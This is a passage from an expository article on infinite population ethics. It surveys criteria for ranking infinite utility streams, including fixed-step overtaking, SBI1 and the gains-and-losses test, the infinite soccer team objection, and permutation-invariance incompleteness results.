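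The fixed-step method also works without adding utilities. Kamaga and Kojima apply it to leximin, which compares the worst-off generations first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Under this rule, the stream of halves is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), since its lowest level is 1/2 rather than 0. For leximin the two ways of building the rule coincide, because two finite lists tie only if one is a rearrangement of the other. In *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up* (2010), Asheim and Banerjee generalise the method by leaving open which rule ranks the finite segments. They derive fixed-step criteria from weaker assumptions than earlier authors used, and show how the strict rankings and ties of the different versions are related.

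Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, takes a different route and keeps completeness. He also keeps fixed-step anonymity and continuity, which requires that small changes in utility do not cause jumps in the ranking. What he weakens is the Pareto condition: a stream must be better only if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. With two further assumptions, about adding repeating streams and about repeating opening segments, he shows that streams with a long-run average must be ranked by it. For other bounded streams several rankings remain possible, and some of them have explicit formulas. One gives each stream u the value

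W(u) = sup (over k) of lim inf (as T → ∞) of the average of u over dates 1, ..., kT.

For each step length k, this ranking finds the level to which the average at the checkpoints keeps falling back in the long run. A stream's score is the highest such level over all k. Both of the block streams above score 1/3, so they rank as equally good. This ranking never reverses a strict ranking made by the fixed-step rule, but it turns some of them into ties, because one extra unit does not change a long-run average.

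## Ranking locations that have no natural order, and whether to keep strong monotonicity

The fixed-step rule needs a list. Dates have a natural order but people do not, so the ranking can depend on the order in which people are listed, even if everyone is included and nobody's utility changes. Philosophers call any assignment of value to locations, ordered or not, a "world". Suppose that everyone has 1 in one world, and that in another world infinitely many of the same people have 2 and the rest, also infinitely many, have 0. If we alternate people with 2 and people with 0, the second world becomes (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). Its running totals at every second place are 2, 4, 6, ..., the same as for (1, 1, 1, ...), so the rule ranks the worlds as equally good. If we list two people with 0 after each person with 2, we get (2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, ...). The totals at every third place are then 2, 4, 6, ...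 against 3, 6, 9, ..., so the second world is worse. If we list two people with 2 before each person with 0, the totals are 4, 8, 12, ... against 3, 6, 9, ..., so the second world is better.

Relisting can also reverse a strict ranking. The rule ranks (3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Asheim and colleagues apply the same reordering to both streams, moving location 2 to the front, the remaining even locations two places earlier, and the odd locations two places later. The streams become (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the second then has the higher running total at every place.

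If the locations are dates, one can reply that the new list is illegitimate because time fixes their order. The reply is weaker if the locations are people, because listing them by generation doesn't settle the order within each generation. Goodman and Lederman also point out that if one generation can contain infinitely many people, there is no natural sequence at all.

### Gains and losses without an order

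Vallentyne and Kagan's 1997 paper starts from what they call the Basic Idea: if two worlds have the same locations, and one is better on every finite set of them, it is better overall. The total over a finite set is finite and doesn't depend on order. But a single location is also a finite set, so the idea applies only when the better world has more at every location. It covers Weak Pareto but not cases in which some locations gain and the rest stay the same.

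Their strengthened version, SBI1, drops the demand that the better world be ahead on every finite set. World U is better than world V if any finite set of locations can be enlarged, by adding finitely many more, so that U leads by at least some fixed positive amount and keeps at least that lead however the set is enlarged further. For example, suppose everyone has 1 in V, while in U one person has −1000 and everyone else has 2. U is behind by 1001 on the unlucky person alone. Once the set also contains 1002 other people, U leads by 1, and adding more people only increases the lead.

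Lauwers and Vallentyne proved that SBI1 is equivalent to a much simpler test, which compares U with V at each location and totals the gains and losses separately. U is better if the total gain exceeds the total loss and the total loss is finite. They then added a second principle for cases where the two totals are finite and equal. SBI1 gives no ranking in these cases because any lead shrinks towards zero. The table applies both principles to examples in which V gives everyone 1.

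| Total gains | Total losses | Ranking | Example of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | The larger total decides; if they match, the worlds are equally good | One person at 0, the others at 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ...: equally good |
| Infinite | Finite | U is better | One person at −1000, everyone else at 2 |
| Finite | Infinite | V is better | One person at 1000, everyone else at 0 |
| Infinite | Infinite | None | Infinitely many people at 2, infinitely many at 0 |

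Lauwers and Vallentyne show that the test ranks U at least as good as V exactly when the limit form of catching-up does so under every possible listing of the locations, so the ranking doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed.

Vallentyne and Kagan's Basic Idea does not entail the strong monotonicity that Lauwers insists on in his title, but their SBI1 does whenever the locations are the same. If nobody has less in U and one person has more, any finite set of people can be expanded to include that person. U then leads by at least the size of that gain on the expanded set and on every finite set that contains it, so U is better under SBI1.

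SBI1 ranks fewer pairs than Lauwers's fixed-step rule. Moving from (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) involves infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 1, so SBI1 gives no ranking, while the fixed-step rule makes the streams equally good. Vallentyne and Kagan go further when locations have a natural distance between them, as dates do. Their principle for such cases, GM, works with bounded regions, such as stretches of time, and can match up the locations of different worlds in ways that preserve distance. But Hamkins and Montero (2000) note in *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* that GM gives only sufficient conditions for one world to be better than another. It cannot by itself establish that two streams are equally good, which is the judgement Lauwers wanted for the pair above.

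Hamkins and Montero also argue that GM contradicts a basic utilitarian idea about adding value. If world V contains every location of U, with the same values, plus some further locations with non-negative values, then V should be at least as good as U.

### The infinite soccer team

In a second paper the same authors turned against the Basic Idea itself. Hamkins and Montero (2000), in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, imagine a soccer team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels are

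(..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...).

A trainer raises every player's level by one unit. Exactly one player had each integer level before the training, and the same is true afterwards, so Hamkins and Montero conclude that the team is no better. They hold that worlds with the same pattern of value are equally good, a principle they call Isomorphism. If the locations have a structure, as dates do, the match between the two patterns must preserve that structure. People have no such structure, so for them Isomorphism amounts to full anonymity. The example counts against Weak Pareto as well as strong monotonicity, because every player gains.

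The conflict with Weak Pareto depends on which utility levels are possible. If utilities can only be whole numbers from 0 up, we can rank worlds by their lowest utility. That ranking ignores all rearrangements and satisfies Weak Pareto, because the lowest utility must rise if everyone gains. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* shows that a numerical measure of welfare can satisfy both anonymity and Weak Pareto exactly when the possible utilities contain no chain ordered like the negative and positive integers. Fleurbaey and Michel's earlier example contains such a chain within a bounded range: ..., 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3/2, 7/4, .... Each location there moves one step up the chain, just as each player does here. Strong monotonicity, by contrast, conflicts with full anonymity even when the only levels are 0 and 1.

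Lauwers and Vallentyne begin their reply with a point from Tim Mulgan's analysis of the example. Suppose that each player improves by one unit and then moves to the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every player has improved, but the talent at each position is unchanged. Whether Weak Pareto applies therefore depends on whether players or positions are the basic bearers of value, just as Cain's example depended on whether to count by person or by date. Lauwers and Vallentyne take positions to be basic for a soccer team and people to be basic in ethics. They agree that the team has not improved if the players move, and they restate the case so that talent rises at every position. Mulgan himself concludes, in *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002), that utilitarians would do best to bypass the wider dispute altogether.

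The argument for the restated case has three steps.

1. Start with a team that has 0 at every position, and raise one position to 1. The sums are finite, 0 before and 1 after. The principle Sum ranks worlds by their sums when these are finite, so the new team is better.
2. Raise all the other positions to 1. Loose Pareto holds that a world is at least as good as another if no location has less in it. The team of 1s is therefore at least as good as the team with a single 1, and by transitivity it is better than the team of 0s.
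3. Compare the original soccer team before and after training. The difference is 1 at every position, exactly as it is between the team of 1s and the team of 0s. Zero Independence holds that adding the same values to both worlds, location by location, never changes their ranking. So the trained team is better.

The same steps work whenever some locations gain and none loses. Sum applies to one of the gains, Loose Pareto applies to the rest, and Zero Independence extends the result to worlds with infinite sums. Together with transitivity, these three principles entail strong monotonicity.

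Hamkins and Montero accept Sum and Loose Pareto, so they must reject Zero Independence. They then have to say that one unit of training at every position improves a team of beginners but does nothing for the team they describe. Lauwers and Vallentyne support Zero Independence by observing that every additive theory satisfies it in finite cases, where only the differences between worlds matter. They add that if utility has no natural zero, we can set the zero point separately for each location, and a ranking should not depend on where we set it. But they concede that one can consistently reject Zero Independence.

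The appeal to finite cases is not decisive, because additive theories also satisfy Isomorphism there. The two principles conflict when one world is a rearrangement of another but has more at some locations and less at none, which cannot happen with finitely many locations. Zero Independence also assumes that we should compare each location with itself, and someone who cares only about the pattern denies this. Still, when the same people exist in both worlds, it is hard to see why a utilitarian should ignore that some of them are better off and none is worse off.

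A similar case arises with dates, where delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) by one date and putting 0 first gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes, subtracting 1 from the value at every date gives the same stream, so any Pareto condition must rank it below the original. This is true even though the delay may look harmless because every original value still arrives.

### When policies change who exists

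The defence of strong monotonicity is much weaker if the two worlds contain different people. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, argue that this is the normal situation in climate policy. Policies affect how many children people have and which children are born. The hundredth person in one future is then not the same person as the hundredth in another, so "no one has less" has no clear meaning.

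We can't rescue the condition by calling one future better than another whenever their people can be matched so that nobody in the first has less than their match and someone has more, because a stream could then be both better and worse than itself. For example, rearranging (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) can produce (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is higher at one place and lower at none, and it can also produce (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is lower at one place and higher at none.

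Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber therefore adopt full anonymity. They do not think its wider range of application is enough to justify it, and they also argue that nobody can observe the identities of future people. If so, a list of well-being levels and any rearrangement of it describe the same prospect and are therefore equally good.

They then ask how much of strong monotonicity can be kept. Given four further conditions, which they regard as fairly innocent, a gain to one person makes a future better only if, before the gain, all but finitely many people were better off than that person by more than some fixed amount. In (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), helping the person at 0 counts as an improvement. In (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), raising one person from 0 to 1 does not, because infinitely many others remain at 0. The conditions also imply that adding people to an infinite population never makes things better. Adding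 a person with low well-being makes things worse, and adding one with high well-being makes no difference.

In a later paper, *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) propose a ranking of this kind. They first list people from the worst-off upwards, which leaves out anyone with infinitely many people at lower levels. If this list ends, they continue it forever with the lowest level around which infinitely many people cluster. They then apply Lauwers and Vallentyne's gains-and-losses test to the new lists. The world of 2s and 0s becomes (0, 0, 0, ...), so it ranks below a world where everyone has 1, however we list the people. But it would still rank lower if 99 people in every hundred had a million and only one had 0, which is a strange result for a view descended from utilitarianism.

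Lauwers directed his 2011 argument about density at a related rule of Zuber and Asheim's. One of his streams gives a million to every generation except those at dates 10, 100, 1000 and so on, which get 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The other gives a million only to the generations at those dates, and the rest get 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in turn. Nearly all generations are rich in the first stream and poor in the second, but full anonymity makes the two equally good. Under Zuber and Asheim's rule, raising one generation in the second stream from 0.75 to 0.76 then makes that stream better than the first, which Lauwers finds hard to defend.

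He limits the objection to generations in sequence and agrees that density is irrelevant for an unordered set of people. The odd numbers make up half of the list 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and a third of the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, ..., but both lists contain the same numbers. This concession doesn't quite justify full anonymity in climate policy. Future people have dates of birth even if nobody can match them across policies, so we can still ask what share of the people born by a given date live well. The argument from identity rules out the person-by-person comparison that strong monotonicity needs, but it doesn't show that we should ignore these shares.

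### Relisting both worlds alike

In the remaining case, the same people exist in both worlds but have no natural order. Goodman and Lederman keep strong monotonicity here and replace full anonymity with a weaker demand, Permutation Invariance, which requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same if we rearrange both in the same way. Strong monotonicity is compatible with this demand because someone who gains before the rearrangement still gains after it.

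The two conditions together rule out a complete ranking. Take the worlds (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Swapping persons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in both worlds turns each into the other, so neither can be better. Suppose they are equally good. Lowering person 1 from 1 to 0 in the first world gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which strong monotonicity ranks below (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and therefore below (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). But swapping persons 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into each other, so each would have to be worse than the other. The original two worlds therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

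Goodman and Lederman credit the incompleteness result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. The result goes further than the Lauwers–Zame theorem, which allows complete rankings that nobody can describe. It also rules out Lauwers's favourite judgement, that these two streams are equally good, when the locations are people. In *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous*, Goodman (2025) proves the related result that any complete ranking that satisfies Permutation Invariance must satisfy full anonymity, and so must give up strong monotonicity.

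Goodman and Lederman use a third condition, Quasi-Independence, to show that neither world in the pair at the start of this section is at least as good as the other. The condition says that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we average both with the same third world, person by person and in the same proportions. Suppose that the world of 2s and 0s were at least as good as 1 for everyone. Divide the people with 0 into two infinite groups. Rearranging people can then give the 2s to any one of the three groups, and it leaves the world of 1s unchanged, so each of the three resulting worlds is at least as good as the world of 1s. By Quasi-Independence, so is their average, which gives everyone 2/3, and this contradicts strong monotonicity. If instead the world of 1s were at least as good, we could divide the people with 2 into two infinite groups, and the same argument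 would make 1 for everyone at least as good as 4/3 for everyone, which also contradicts strong monotonicity.

More generally, Goodman and Lederman prove that when each world contains only finitely many different utility levels, no ranking that satisfies the three conditions can compare more pairs than the gains-and-losses test. So SBI1's failure to rank infinite gains against infinite losses is not a defect. Lauwers and Vallentyne had tried to establish something similar in 2004 with a condition that allowed infinitely many simultaneous transfers from people above zero to people below it. Goodman and Lederman found that this condition contradicts the test it was supposed to support. Suppose infinitely many people have 2 and infinitely many have −2. This world is better than one in which the first group has 1 and the second still has −2. Transfers can bring everyone in the better world to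 0, so the condition would make 0 for everyone better than the world of 1s and −2s. But the test does not rank those two worlds, because moving from one to the other involves infinite gains and infinite losses. A narrower condition, covering only comparisons with a world of zeros, avoids the contradiction, though Goodman and Lederman think it does little more than restate the test.

Their own result depends on Quasi-Independence, which excludes some egalitarian views. Without it, a ranking can satisfy the other two conditions and still count a change as an improvement when infinitely many people gain 2 and infinitely many lose 1, because each gain is larger than each loss. The result also depends on the limit on utility levels. Suppose that infinitely many people gain 1 each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Both totals are infinite, so the test gives no ranking, but Goodman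 and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies all three conditions and counts the change as an improvement. It is still an open question whether any ranking is the most complete one possible in this wider setting.
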